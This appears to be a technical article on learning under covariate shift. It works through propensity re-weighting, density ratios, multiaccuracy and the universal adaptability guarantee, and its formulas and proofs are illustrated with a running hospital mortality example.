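# Target-independent learning by propensity re-weighting: one model trained on a source population and used on unseen targets

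## Covariate shift, propensity scores and the problem of many targets

Target-independent learning trains a predictive model on one population to give usable answers about others, including populations whose make-up nobody knew during training. It addresses distribution shift, a problem in statistics and machine learning in which the data change between where analysts build a model and where they use it. Survey researchers, epidemiologists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on versions of this problem, mostly for one known population at a time.

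Suppose a hospital has followed its patients for years and recorded each patient's inputs (age, diagnoses, test results) and an outcome, such as whether the patient died within a year. A second hospital has the inputs for its own patients but no outcomes yet, and its managers want to know what death rate to expect. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) introduces the problem with a similar case. Random samples from hospitals across the country would be the proper basis for an answer, but collecting them takes a lot of coordination. Data from a single hospital are cheap and easy to collect, but may describe patients quite unlike those elsewhere.

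Models often perform worse on patients from outside the population they were trained on. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a systematic review of models for intensive care, found that only a third of the studies had tested their model on independent data. Studies that reported both internal and external results often showed a drop of nearly 0.05 to 0.1 in AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not. The drop was common among models from a single centre. Differences between patients may not fully explain it, since the review also lists laboratory reference ranges, coding standards and clinical workflows among the possible causes.

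The *source* is the population that supplied the labelled training data, meaning records with known outcomes. A *target* is a population on which someone later uses the model. Statisticians call the recorded inputs covariates. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs differs between source and target, but the distribution of the outcome given the input stays the same. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in which hospitals differ in the demographics of their patients, but the same symptoms indicate the same disease everywhere. The assumption that the outcome distribution given the input stays the same is substantial, and unlabelled target records cannot confirm it. When it fails, the problem is called concept shift, which the methods below do not correct.

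Suppose the source hospital's patients are 80% young and 20% old, and the target hospital's are 30% young and 70% old. In both hospitals, 10% of the young and 60% of the old have the outcome. The average rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20 at the source and 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.45 at the target. Applying the source rate to the target hospital would underestimate the number of cases there by more than half.

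### From a source average to a target average

Write p_s(x) for the share of the source with inputs x, and p_t(x) for the share of the target. (For continuous inputs these are densities, and the sums below become integrals.) The *density ratio* is

w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x),

which is how much more common x is in the target than in the source. For the young it is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375, and for the old 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5.

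The average outcome in the target is the sum, over all kinds of patient, of how common each kind is there times its average outcome:

E_t[Y] = Σ p_t(x) · E[Y | x].

Here E[Y | x] needs no subscript, because under covariate shift it is the same in both populations. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_s(x) gives

E_t[Y] = Σ p_s(x) · w(x) · E[Y | x] = E_s[w(X) · Y].

The right-hand side is an average over the source alone, so it uses no target outcomes. The division requires overlap, which means every kind of patient in the target must also occur in the source. Otherwise, p_s(x) is zero for some target patients.

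In a source sample of 1,000 patients, 80 of the 800 young patients have the outcome. Each counts as 0.375 of a case, for a total of 30. Of the 200 old patients, 120 have the outcome, and each counts as 3.5 cases, for a total of 420. Together that makes 450 cases per 1,000 patients, which is the correct 0.45. The weights average to 1 over the source, so the re-weighted sample still has a total weight of 1,000, but the 200 old patients now account for 70% of it. Ten extra cases among them by chance would raise the plain source average by 0.01 and the re-weighted average by 0.035.

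Counting works for two groups. It does not work for forty laboratory values, where almost every record is unique and p_s(x) and p_t(x) are hopeless to estimate one at a time. The usual way round is to pool source and target records in equal parts, ignore the outcomes, and ask how probable it is that a record with inputs x came from the source. That probability is the *propensity score*, e(x). By Bayes' rule,

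e(x) = p_s(x) / (p_s(x) + p_t(x)), and so (1 − e(x)) / e(x) = w(x).

A young patient in the pool comes from the source with probability 0.8 / 1.1, or about 0.727, and an old patient with probability 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.222. The odds against coming from the source are again 0.375 for the young patient and 3.5 for the old one.

| | Young | Old | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% | 0.20 |
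| Share of target | 30% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Outcome rate, both populations | 10% | 60% | |
| Propensity score e(x) | 0.727 | 0.222 | |
| Density ratio w(x) | 0.375 | 3.5 | |

Any classifier that outputs a probability can thus replace two density estimates. The source and target samples need not be the same size. *KMM-CP* (2026), a paper on prediction intervals under covariate shift, gives the general formula, which multiplies the classifier's odds by the ratio of the source's share of the pool to the target's. With 1,000 source records and 250 target records, the old group contains 200 from the source and 175 from the target. The odds are 175 / 200 = 0.875, and multiplying by 1,000 / 250 gives 3.5 again.

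Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, introduced the propensity score for studies without randomisation, in which the treated and the untreated differ from the outset. They defined it as the probability that a person receives a treatment, given that person's covariates. They proved that among people with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in both groups, so adjusting for the score alone removes the bias due to all the observed covariates. The result on treatment effects needs two conditions: given the covariates, treatment must be independent of how the person would respond with it and without it, and everyone must have some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If "receives the treatment" is replaced with "belongs to the source", the first condition becomes the covariate-shift assumption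 and the second becomes overlap.

*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* (Shiba and Kawahara, 2021) explains that in a treatment study, the treated get weight 1 / e(x) and the untreated get 1 / (1 − e(x)), so that both groups come to resemble the whole population. For example, if men smoke more than women and also die younger, female smokers and male non-smokers get the larger weights. For a shift between populations, the weight is instead the odds, (1 − e(x)) / e(x), because the aim is to make the source resemble the target.

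### Fitting the weights

*Inverse propensity weighting* applies the identity. The analyst chooses a class of candidate propensity scores, usually logistic regressions, and picks the one that best separates unlabelled source records from unlabelled target records. She then averages the labelled source outcomes, weighted by the fitted odds. Kim and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased if the class contains the true score.

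Small errors in the score can become large errors in the weight. Suppose a kind of patient is rare in the source and has a true score of 0.02, so the correct weight is 49. A classifier that puts the score at 0.01 is off by only one percentage point, but it gives a weight of 99. *KMM-CP* notes that classifier-based ratios are sensitive to badly calibrated probabilities and can have high variance when the two populations overlap little. Shiba and Kawahara advise leaving out variables that affect only the treatment and not the outcome, since these inflate the variance without removing any bias. In the hospital case, such a variable might be the layout of an admission form, which identifies the hospital almost perfectly but has no bearing on who dies. A classifier that relied on it would produce extreme weights without reducing bias.

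Estimating density ratios is still an active subject. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*, fit the logarithm of the ratio directly with boosted decision trees, that is, a sum of small trees in which each new one corrects what the earlier ones left over. They avoid dividing one estimated density by another because the division can magnify errors wherever the denominator is small. Their trees minimise

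½ E_t[exp(−g(X)/2)] + ½ E_s[exp(g(X)/2)],

written here with the target on top of the ratio. The minimum lies at g(x) = log w(x). For the old patients in the example this means minimising 0.7 exp(−g/2) + 0.2 exp(g/2), and setting the derivative to zero gives exp(g) = 3.5.

Liu and Guo also prove how fast the trees learn, without assuming that the ratio is bounded. With N records from each population, d inputs and a log-ratio of smoothness α, the excess risk falls as N to the power −2α / (2α + d), up to logarithmic factors. This matches the classical best possible rate for estimating smooth functions. The proof requires conditions on the tails and assumes that each round of boosting makes enough progress. Learning slows as the number of inputs grows. For α = 1, halving the error bound takes about four times as many records with two inputs and about 64 times as many with ten, and half of those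 records have to come from the target.

The same weights can also be used to train a model, which is how they entered machine learning. This use is usually credited to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which was written with sample surveys and designed experiments in mind. Its main result is that if the model's form is wrong, the best weight for each training record in large samples is the density ratio, while ordinary unweighted fitting is best if the form is right. In the two-group example, a model with one constant for everybody has the wrong form. An unweighted fit gives 0.20, and a weighted fit gives 0.45, which is right on average for this target. A model with a separate rate for each group has the right form and gives 0.10 and 0.60 with or without weights.

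Weighting does not always help when a model performs poorly on a new population. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* compared models across several hospitals and found that a model trained at one hospital generally did worse at another than that hospital's own model. Patients' characteristics differed between hospitals, but adjusting for this with inverse probability weights brought little benefit. The relation between characteristics and readmission may also have differed between hospitals, or the estimated weights may have been too noisy to help, but the comparison alone is not enough to tell which.

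### Averaging predictions instead

There is another route to the target average, and it involves no density ratio. Train a model f on the labelled source data, run it on the target's unlabelled records, and average the predictions:

imputation estimate = E_t[f(X)].

In *Universal Adaptability*, the slides of a talk on the same work, Kim and Kern point out that a perfect model, with f(x) = E[Y | x], would give the correct average in every target, whatever its make-up. A model that predicts 0.10 for the young and 0.60 for the old is perfect in this sense, and its average over the target is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.45. No one can expect to learn a perfect model from real data with many inputs, so we need to know which imperfections make the target average wrong.

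The usual check on a model's probabilities is *calibration*, which requires that, for every value v, a share v of the records with prediction v have the outcome. Calibration on the source is far too weak to ensure accurate estimates on a target. For example, a model that predicts 0.20 for every patient is perfectly calibrated on a source where 20% of patients have the outcome. On the target, its imputation estimate is still 0.20, but the true rate is 0.45. The predictions are too high by 0.10 for the young and too low by 0.40 for the old. These errors cancel in the source's 80/20 mix of young and old patients, but not in the target's mix.

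Inverse propensity weighting would have detected this, so it may seem safer, but its drawback is which data it needs and when it needs them.

| Method | Data for the fit | Data for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | Unlabelled source and target records | Labelled source records, weighted for this target |
| Imputation | Labelled source records | Unlabelled target records |

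An analyst can finish fitting an imputation model before any target exists. With propensity weighting, she can't begin until the target's records arrive, and she still needs the source's labelled records to fit the final model. The source hospital must therefore either share its patients' outcomes or run the computation for everyone who asks.

For a single target this is a nuisance at most. But a propensity score is specific to one pair of populations, so each new target needs a new score. Suppose a third hospital has 60% young patients and 40% old. Its density ratios are 0.75 and 2, and its average outcome is 0.30. The weights fitted for the first target would again give 0.45, which is 50% too high. So the third hospital must supply its own sample, and somebody must run another regression. The same is true for the fourth hospital, and for the first one again in a few years if its patients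 have aged. Kim and colleagues observe that the demands on data and computation may be prohibitive for populations with few resources, which are often the ones that could not collect outcomes. The model with rates of 0.10 and 0.60 gives 0.30 for the third hospital without refitting.

The constant model gives 0.20 there, and it would have passed the usual check at the source. Before publishing a model, a source hospital needs a test that the constant model fails and that the hospital can run on its own labelled data. Multiaccuracy is such a test. It requires the model's errors on the source to average to zero, within a set tolerance, under every re-weighting in a chosen family, where the re-weightings represent unseen targets.

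## Requiring errors to average out under every re-weighting

Let f(x) be the model's predicted probability of the outcome, and let C be a class of functions that each give a weight c(x) to every kind of record. The model satisfies *multiaccuracy* over C, with tolerance α, if

|E_s[c(X) · (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α for every c in C.

Y − f(X) is the prediction error. For a single patient it is rarely small, because the outcome is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies in between, but errors can cancel over many patients. If c is the density ratio of a real target, the average of the source errors weighted by c equals the model's average error on that target, by the same identity that turned a source average into a target average.

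In the two-group example, the constant model's average errors, −0.10 among the young and 0.40 among the old, cancel on the source. Weighted by the density ratio of the first target, they do not:

0.8 × 0.375 × (−0.10) + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0.40 = −0.03 + 0.28 = 0.25.

This equals the model's error on the target, 0.45 − 0.20. A source hospital whose class of weight functions included this one would have rejected the constant model before any target existed. The model with rates of 0.10 and 0.60 has an average error of zero within each group, so it passes under any weights that depend only on age group.

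### Subgroups as re-weightings

The condition comes from research on algorithmic fairness. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender that predicts who will repay a loan. In one disadvantaged community, most people are unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm that maximises the lender's returns may focus on distinguishing between applicants elsewhere and give everyone in this community the same low probability. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated there, but the lender still turns away the members who would have repaid.

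To fix this, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues required correct predictions in every subgroup that a simple rule can pick out, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. The subgroups may overlap, and they need not involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute. The weaker version of the requirement is that the average prediction in each subgroup must be within α of the average true probability. They called this "accurate in expectation", and later papers call it multiaccuracy. The stronger version, *multicalibration*, requires calibration inside every subgroup.

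Requiring accuracy on all subgroups would be too strict, because once the outcomes are in, an auditor can always find people who did better than predicted, such as the borrowers who happened to repay. The algorithm may have overlooked something about them, or they may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require accuracy only on the subgroups that someone could have identified efficiently from the recorded data. Re-weightings need a similar limit. If C contained every function of the inputs, and every record were unique, some function would put all its weight on the patients whose outcomes exceeded their predictions. On a finite sample, only a model that had memorised the outcomes would then pass.

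A subgroup S can be written as a function that is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. Dividing this function by P_s(S), the subgroup's share of the source, gives the density ratio for a target consisting only of members of S. If S is the old patients, whose share is 0.2, the ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5 for the old and 0 for the young. So the fairness researchers were already protecting a model against a family of shifts, although very abrupt ones.

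The division matters for small groups. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies the tolerance to the average error inside each subgroup. If we use the undivided 0/1 function in the formula above, the average error inside the subgroup can be as large as α / P_s(S). With α = 0.01 and a subgroup that makes up 1% of the source, the bound is 1, which every model satisfies.

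Kim and colleagues replaced the 0/1 functions with real-valued ones, which allows for targets in which everyone is still present but some kinds of people are more common. They call their condition multicalibration, but explain in a footnote that it is the weaker variant, often called multiaccuracy.

### Calibration and low error are different requirements

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, put the variants into one formula by letting the weight depend on the prediction as well as on the inputs. In a slightly more general notation, the requirement is

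|E_s[c(f(X), X) · (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α.

If the weight c depends on x alone, the requirement is multiaccuracy. If c depends on the prediction alone, and α is zero for every such c, the requirement is plain calibration. In multicalibration, c depends on both x and the prediction. For example, c could be 1 for old patients with a prediction between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0 for everyone else.

Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy implies the other. The constant model is calibrated but not multiaccurate. For the reverse case, suppose the source hospital's model predicts 0.60 for the old, but for the young it predicts 0 if the patient's record number is even and 0.20 if it is odd. The average prediction for the young is 0.10, which is correct, so no weighting by age group can reveal an error. But the model is not calibrated, because 10% of the patients with a prediction of 0 have the outcome.

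| Condition | Weights may depend on | Constant model | Record-number model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | Nothing | Passes | Passes |
| Calibration | Prediction | Passes | Fails |
| Multiaccuracy | Age group | Fails | Passes |
| Multicalibration | Both | Fails | Fails |

The record-number model is good for estimating a target's death rate, provided that about half of the young patients there have even record numbers, but it is dangerous for deciding how to treat one patient. Gopalan and colleagues list several properties that follow from multicalibration but not from multiaccuracy alone, including guarantees of low loss and valid confidence intervals for subgroups. However, multiaccuracy needs fewer labelled records. The number it needs grows as 1/α², even when the outcome has many categories, whereas the number needed for full multicalibration grows exponentially with the number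 of categories.

They also study conditions in between. The first step up from multiaccuracy multiplies each weight c(x) by the prediction f(x). The record-number model already fails this condition. Among the young, half the patients have a prediction of 0 and contribute nothing, and the other half contribute 0.20 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.02, so the average is −0.01 instead of zero.

Low average error is also a separate property, usually measured by the mean squared error, E_s[(Y − f(X))²], which is 0.16 for the constant model and 0.12 for the perfect one. In practice, the perfect model's error is unknown. Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out in their survey of calibration, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that a large squared error may mean that the model is poor or that the outcome is inherently random, and the loss alone does not distinguish the two. A weighted average error,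 by contrast, has a known ideal value of zero, which the perfect model attains under every weighting.

A model with a low squared error on the source can also have a large error on a target. Suppose a model is perfect except on a group that makes up 1% of the source, where it predicts a death rate of 0.10 and the true rate is 0.60. This adds only 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025 to the squared error. On a target where half the patients belong to the group, the predicted death rate is too low by 0.25. Conversely, a model whose errors average out across subgroups can have a large squared error. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a model that randomly assigns 0 or 1 to each person in a population where everyone's true probability is 1/2. Its errors average out in every simple subgroup, so it is multiaccurate, but its squared error is 0.5, twice that of predicting 1/2 for everyone.

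### Building the class from propensity scores

Which functions should C contain? Kim and colleagues start from the propensity scores that an analyst would have been willing to fit if the target had been available. Let s(x) be a candidate score for some future target. Its odds give the weight

c(x) = (1 − s(x)) / s(x),

and C contains one such function for every s in the chosen family. No candidate needs to be fitted to anything, since there is not yet a target to fit it to.

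For a logistic regression, s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·x))), and the odds simplify to

c(x) = exp(−a − b·x).

The class therefore consists of exponentials of linear functions. If x is 1 for the old and 0 for the young, the first target's density ratio is exp(−0.981 + 2.234x), which is in the class and equals 0.375 for the young and 3.5 for the old. With only two groups, every possible target that contains both is in the class. This is no longer true with richer inputs. If x is age in years, each additional year multiplies the weight by the same factor, so the class covers targets skewed towards older or younger patients, but not a hospital with many infants and many people over eighty. Adding the square of age to the regression would cover that hospital.

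The constants a and b need limits. If a may take any value, multiplying a weight function by 1,000 gives another member of the class and multiplies the weighted error by 1,000. A model could then meet a fixed tolerance only if every weighted error were exactly zero. A true density ratio averages to 1 over the source, so a natural fix is to rescale each candidate weight function to average 1 as well. The constant b then determines how extreme the shifts may be. Large values of b produce weights concentrated on a few source patients, which makes the weighted errors mostly noise.

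### Real and simulated outcomes

We can also understand multiaccuracy as a limit on what an outside tester could discover. Any model that outputs probabilities can simulate outcomes by labeling a patient with inputs x as a case with probability f(x). Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that receives patient files with either real or simulated outcomes and has to tell which it received. A model is *outcome indistinguishable* to a class of testers if each tester's probability of answering "real" differs by at most ε between the two.

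Let Ỹ be the simulated outcome. Its average given x is f(x), so for any weights

E_s[c(X) · Y] − E_s[c(X) · Ỹ] = E_s[c(X) · (Y − f(X))].

Multiaccuracy bounds the right-hand side by α, so a tester who can compute only these weighted averages sees a difference of at most α between real and simulated data.

For 1,000 source patients, the constant model simulates on average 160 cases among the young and 40 among the old. The real numbers are 80 and 120. Both total 200, so a tester who only counts cases can't tell the simulated data from the real data. Weighting each young case by 0.375 and each old case by 3.5 gives 30 + 420 = 450 for the real data and 60 + 140 = 200 for the simulated data. The difference of 250 per 1,000 patients is the 0.25 found earlier.

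Dwork and colleagues prove that the correspondence works in both directions for testers that see one patient's inputs and outcome. Given a subgroup S, they construct a tester that answers 1 if the patient belongs to S and has the outcome. Its average answers on real and simulated data differ by the share of patients in S times the average error in S, so if the tester can't tell the data apart, the predictions are accurate on average over S. Conversely, any deterministic tester defines two subgroups, the patients for whom it answers 1 if they have the outcome and those for whom it answers 1 if they do not. If the average error in each is at most ε/2, the tester's advantage is at most ε.

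If testers also see the prediction, passing their tests corresponds to multicalibration. These testers would quickly expose the record-number model, because among patients with a prediction of 0, none of the simulated ones has the outcome but 10% of the real ones do. Dwork and colleagues also consider testers who may query the model about other patients or read its code. The models they construct to pass these tests grow exponentially in 1/ε², and they show that polynomial growth is impossible under plausible assumptions from complexity theory.

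A model can pass such a test without having found the true probabilities. Suppose half of a population is certain to have the outcome and half is certain not to, but no efficient computation on the inputs can tell the halves apart. Then no efficient test can distinguish a prediction of 1/2 for everyone from the truth. That prediction would be badly wrong on a target drawn mostly from one half, but the density ratio of that target would be as hard to compute as the outcome itself, so no practical class C would contain it.

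### Linear combinations

A model that passes for a few weight functions also passes for many that nobody checked. Suppose the condition holds for c_1, …, c_k with tolerance α, and the density ratio of some target is w(x) = λ_1 c_1(x) + … + λ_k c_k(x). The weighted error under w is the same combination of the k weighted errors, so

|E_s[w(X) · (Y − f(X))]| ≤ α · (|λ_1| + … + |λ_k|).

The constant function 1 represents the source itself, and w is the density ratio of the first target. The third hospital's patients are distributed like a mixture of 60% source and 40% first target, so its density ratios, 0.75 and 2, equal 0.6 + 0.4w(x). These coefficients are positive and add up to 1, so the tolerance is still α. A geriatric hospital with only old patients has density ratios of 0 and 5, which equal −0.6 + 1.6w(x). The absolute values of these coefficients add up to 2.2, so the tolerance becomes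 2.2α. In general, the tolerance stays at α for mixtures of the populations the analyst planned for and grows for targets further out in the same direction.

### Least squares already does some of this

Suppose an analyst chooses functions φ_1(x), …, φ_k(x) as the columns of an ordinary regression and fits f(x) = b_1 φ_1(x) + … + b_k φ_k(x) by minimising the squared error on the source. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives

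E_s[φ_j(X) · (Y − f(X))] = 0 for every j.

This is multiaccuracy over the columns, with a tolerance of zero. Gopalan and colleagues note this and add that minimising the logistic loss also achieves it, with the advantage that predictions stay between 0 and 1. The weighted error is also zero for every target whose density ratio is linear in the columns, by the argument about linear combinations. These errors are exactly zero on the training records, and zero up to sampling error on the source population.

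In the example, a regression with only a constant predicts 0.20 for everyone. With the density ratio as a second column, least squares gives 0.04 + 0.16w(x), which is 0.10 for the young and 0.60 for the old. The regression needs both columns. With the density ratio alone, the coefficient is about 0.176, and the predictions are 0.066 for the young and 0.615 for the old. These are right on average for the first target, but they average 0.285 for the third hospital, where the true rate is 0.30.

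Economists and statisticians reached the same point from another direction. Averaging a regression's predictions over a target is a way of re-weighting the source outcomes, even if the analyst never thinks about weights. Let m_t be the vector of the columns' averages over the target, and M the matrix of source averages of their products. The least-squares formula then turns the average prediction into

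E_t[f(X)] = E_s[w̃(X) · Y], with w̃(x) = m_tᵀ M⁻¹ φ(x).

For a regression on a constant and an indicator for old age, the implicit weights depend on the target only through its 70% share of old patients. The weights are w̃(x) = 0.375 + 3.125 · old(x). They equal 0.375 for young patients and 3.5 for old patients, the same values as the density ratios.

*Oaxaca-Blinder as a Reweighting Estimator* (Kline, 2011) proved such a result for a method that economists have used since the 1970s to study wage gaps. The method fits a regression to one group and averages its predictions over another. It is a propensity re-weighting estimator in which the odds of belonging to the second group are linear in the covariates. A conference version, *Blinder-Oaxaca as a Reweighting Estimator*, concludes that the method is *doubly robust*, meaning that in large samples it gives the right target average if either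 the outcome or the odds are truly linear in the covariates.

Doubly robust methods usually need an explicit correction. The analyst fits a model f and weights w separately, and estimates the target average as

E_t[f(X)] + E_s[w(X) · (Y − f(X))].

The second term uses the weighted error to correct the imputation estimate, and it requires weights for the particular target. A multiaccurate model makes this term small in advance for every w in the class. The term is exactly zero for ordinary least squares with linear weights, but generally not for a penalised regression, which shrinks the coefficients to reduce noise.

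Bruns-Smith, Dukes and colleagues (2023) show in *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* that if the model and the weights are both linear in the same columns, the corrected estimate equals that of a single regression, whose coefficients combine the penalised ones with those of ordinary least squares. The less the analyst penalises the weights, the closer the estimate is to that of ordinary least squares, and with no penalty on the weights the two are equal. They found that the estimate reduced to ordinary least squares in a re-analysis of LaLonde's 1986 data on a job-training programme. They also warn that choosing the penalty by cross-validating the weights alone can produce ordinary least squares even when it is far from the best estimator. Multiaccuracy calls for the same caution, because a regression with as many columns as records can fit every outcome exactly. Every weighted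 error on the training sample is then zero, but the model may be worthless on new patients.

A linear regression's errors also need not average out under the exponential weights that come from logistic scores. Suppose the source divides equally into four groups by whether patients are old and whether they have diabetes. The outcome rate is 50% for old patients with diabetes and 10% for everyone else. A regression on a constant, age and diabetes predicts 40% for old patients with diabetes, 20% for those with one of the two characteristics and 0% for those with neither. Now take a target where 90% of patients are old and, independently, 90% have diabetes. A logistic score with the same two inputs describes this shift exactly, giving the three sets of patients weights of 3.24, 0.36 and 0.04 respectively. But the regression predicts an average rate of 36% in the target, while the true rate is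 42.4%.

Adding a column for the combination of old age and diabetes would remove the error. But forty inputs form 780 such pairs, not counting triples, and most of the columns would only add noise. To protect against all logistic shifts, an analyst therefore needs a procedure that searches the class for weights under which the errors don't average out, and corrects the model only for those.

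## Universal adaptability: the guarantee and its proof

A model that passes the test for every weight function in C estimates the target average to within α whenever the target's density ratio is in C. Real targets will rarely match a candidate exactly. If the source hospital prepared for a target with 30% young and 70% old patients, the next hospital may have 35% and 65%. Kim and colleagues proved a theorem that covers such approximate matches, stated as a comparison with inverse propensity weighting.

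### Definition and theorem

Let Σ be a class of propensity scores, and let C contain the weight functions built from their odds, as before. For a target t, let c_t be the weight function from the score that best fits the shift from the source to t. Inverse propensity weighting with this score estimates the average outcome as E_s[c_t(X) · Y]. A model f is *universally adaptable* with allowance β if, for every target t,

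|E_t[Y] − E_t[f(X)]| ≤ |E_t[Y] − E_s[c_t(X) · Y]| + β.

The left-hand side is the error of the imputation estimate, and the first term on the right is the error of the weighting estimate. An analyst must fit a new c_t for each target but keeps the same f.

The theorem assumes that outcomes and predictions lie between 0 and 1, and that f is multiaccurate over C with tolerance α. The inequality then holds on any target with β = α + Δ(c), for any c in C, where

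Δ(c) = E_s[|w(X) − c(X)|]

is the *misspecification error*, the average gap over the source between the true density ratio and the candidate. If C contains the true density ratio, Δ is zero for that candidate and the allowance is just α.

The paper's printed formula for Δ uses the odds s / (1 − s). This looks like a slip, because the proof uses the gap between the weights, which are the inverse, (1 − s) / s. The distinction matters for rare groups. With a true score of 0.02 and a candidate score of 0.01, the printed odds differ by about 0.01, but the weights are 49 and 99, a difference of 50.

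### The proof

A direct proof has four steps. The first rewrites the target error as a weighted source error:

E_t[Y] − E_t[f(X)] = E_s[w(X) · (Y − f(X))].

This step uses overlap, since w(x) must exist for every kind of patient in the target. It also uses part of the covariate-shift assumption, namely that the average outcome given x is the same in both populations, though the spread of outcomes given x may differ.

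Next, add and subtract a candidate c from the class:

E_s[w(X) · (Y − f(X))] = E_s[c(X) · (Y − f(X))] + E_s[(w(X) − c(X)) · (Y − f(X))].

This step is algebra and requires no assumptions. The first term on the right is at most α in absolute value because f is multiaccurate and c belongs to C. This bound is the only part of the proof that depends on how the model was trained.

The last step bounds the second term. Outcomes and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, so |Y − f(X)| is at most 1, and

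|E_s[(w(X) − c(X)) · (Y − f(X))]| ≤ E_s[|w(X) − c(X)|] = Δ(c).

For an outcome on another scale, such as a hospital bill of up to 50,000 dollars, the bound on this term would be 50,000 · Δ(c) dollars. Adding the two parts gives

|E_t[Y] − E_t[f(X)]| ≤ α + Δ(c).

This holds for every c in C, so the candidate closest to the true density ratio gives the best bound. The theorem follows because the error of the weighting estimate is never negative, so adding it to the right-hand side keeps the inequality true.

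The hospital with 35% young and 65% old patients has density ratios of 0.4375 and 3.25. If C contains only the density ratio of the first target, which is 0.375 for the young and 3.5 for the old, then Δ = 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10, and a model with α = 0 can be off by at most 0.10. The regression on the density ratio alone is such a model. It predicts 0.066 for the young and 0.615 for the old, so its average over the new target is 0.423, which is 0.002 below the true rate of 0.425.

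The actual error is far below the bound because the last step treats every prediction as if it could be off by 1. If we first average the outcomes of patients with the same x, the step gives a sharper bound,

E_s[|w(X) − c(X)| · |E[Y | X] − f(X)|].

The gap in the weights is thus multiplied by the model's error, which here is 0.034 for the young and 0.015 for the old. An analyst can't compute this sharper bound because she doesn't know E[Y | x], but it explains why a reasonable model usually does much better than the bound α + Δ.

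### What "competes with propensity scoring" means

The proof bounds the model's error outright, and the propensity estimate enters only at the end, as a term that makes the bound looser. The comparison rests on the fact that the same Δ also limits the error of weighting:

|E_t[Y] − E_s[c(X) · Y]| = |E_s[(w(X) − c(X)) · Y]| ≤ Δ(c).

If some candidate is close to the true density ratio, weighting with it gives a nearly correct estimate, and so does imputation with any model that passed the test. The theorem doesn't imply that the model will do about as well as weighting on every target.

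Suppose a source has equal numbers of men and women, 20% of each have the outcome, and C contains only the constant weight 1. The target is 90% women, so the true density ratios are 1.8 for women and 0.2 for men, and Δ is 0.8. The weighting estimate gives women too little weight and men too much, but it is still exactly right because both groups have the same rate. A model that predicts 10% for women and 30% for men has errors that average to zero on the source, so it passes with α = 0. Its average over the target, however, is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12 instead of 0.20. It would therefore be false to claim that the model's error exceeds the weighting estimate's error by at most α.

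In a more extreme version, every woman and no man has the outcome, and the model predicts the reverse. Its average is still correct on the source, but on the target it is 0.10 while the true rate is 0.90, so the error is 0.8, the full allowance Δ. The weighting estimate is 0.50, which is off by 0.4. If the candidate weights average to 1, the weighting estimate can't err by more than Δ/2, because the excess weight on some groups equals the shortfall on others. The worst-case errors of the two methods are therefore equal only to within a factor of two.

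The model can also be more accurate than weighting. For the hospital with 65% old patients, weighting with the first target's density ratio gives 0.45, an error of 0.025, which is about ten times the model's error. The definition also leaves out sampling noise, because it compares averages over whole populations. Extreme weights make a weighting estimate noisy in finite samples, as Kim and colleagues saw in their experiments with survey data.

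The theorem holds whichever member of Σ is the competitor. The paper uses the best-fitting score. In slides on the work, Kim and colleagues use the score that gives the smallest error in the target average, a tougher competitor that can't be identified without knowing the target's outcomes. The bound of α + Δ implies both versions because it contains no propensity error.

A more serious qualification is that Δ depends on the target. The definition uses a single β for all targets, but the theorem gives a different value for each one. The slides describe Δ as a constant, independent of the model, but it is constant only once the source, the target and the class are fixed. A source hospital can measure α on its own data, but it can't know Δ for a target that doesn't exist yet.

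Suppose a model has passed for two candidates, the constant 1 and the first target's density ratio. The bounds on its error are then:

| Old patients in the target | Using the nearer candidate | Using a linear combination |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | α | α |
| 65% | α + 0.10 | α |
| 40% | α + 0.40 | α |
| 100% | α + 0.60 | 2.2α |

The last column uses the earlier result that a model which passes for several weight functions also passes for their linear combinations, with a tolerance that grows with the coefficients. Both kinds of bound are special cases of

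|E_t[Y] − E_t[f(X)]| ≤ α · (|λ_1| + … + |λ_k|) + E_s[|w(X) − λ_1 c_1(X) − … − λ_k c_k(X)|],

which holds for any coefficients. With two groups, some combination always matches w exactly and the last term disappears. With forty inputs there will usually be a remainder, and the best coefficients balance it against the larger tolerance.

### Why not just train a more accurate model?

One could object that the source hospital could ignore re-weightings and just train the most accurate model it can. Kim and colleagues show in their slides that a perfect regression model is universally adaptable with an allowance of zero for every class Σ, because it gives the right average on every target under covariate shift.

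Kim and colleagues reply that learning the perfect model is infeasible. It would also be more than anyone needs, because it is valid under every possible shift, and an analyst only has to prepare for a restricted class. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how much an accurate but imperfect model guarantees. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer:

|E_t[Y] − E_t[f(X)]| ≤ √E_s[w(X)²] · √E_s[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²].

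The second factor measures the model's inaccuracy on the source. The first grows with the size of the shift, and it can be large.

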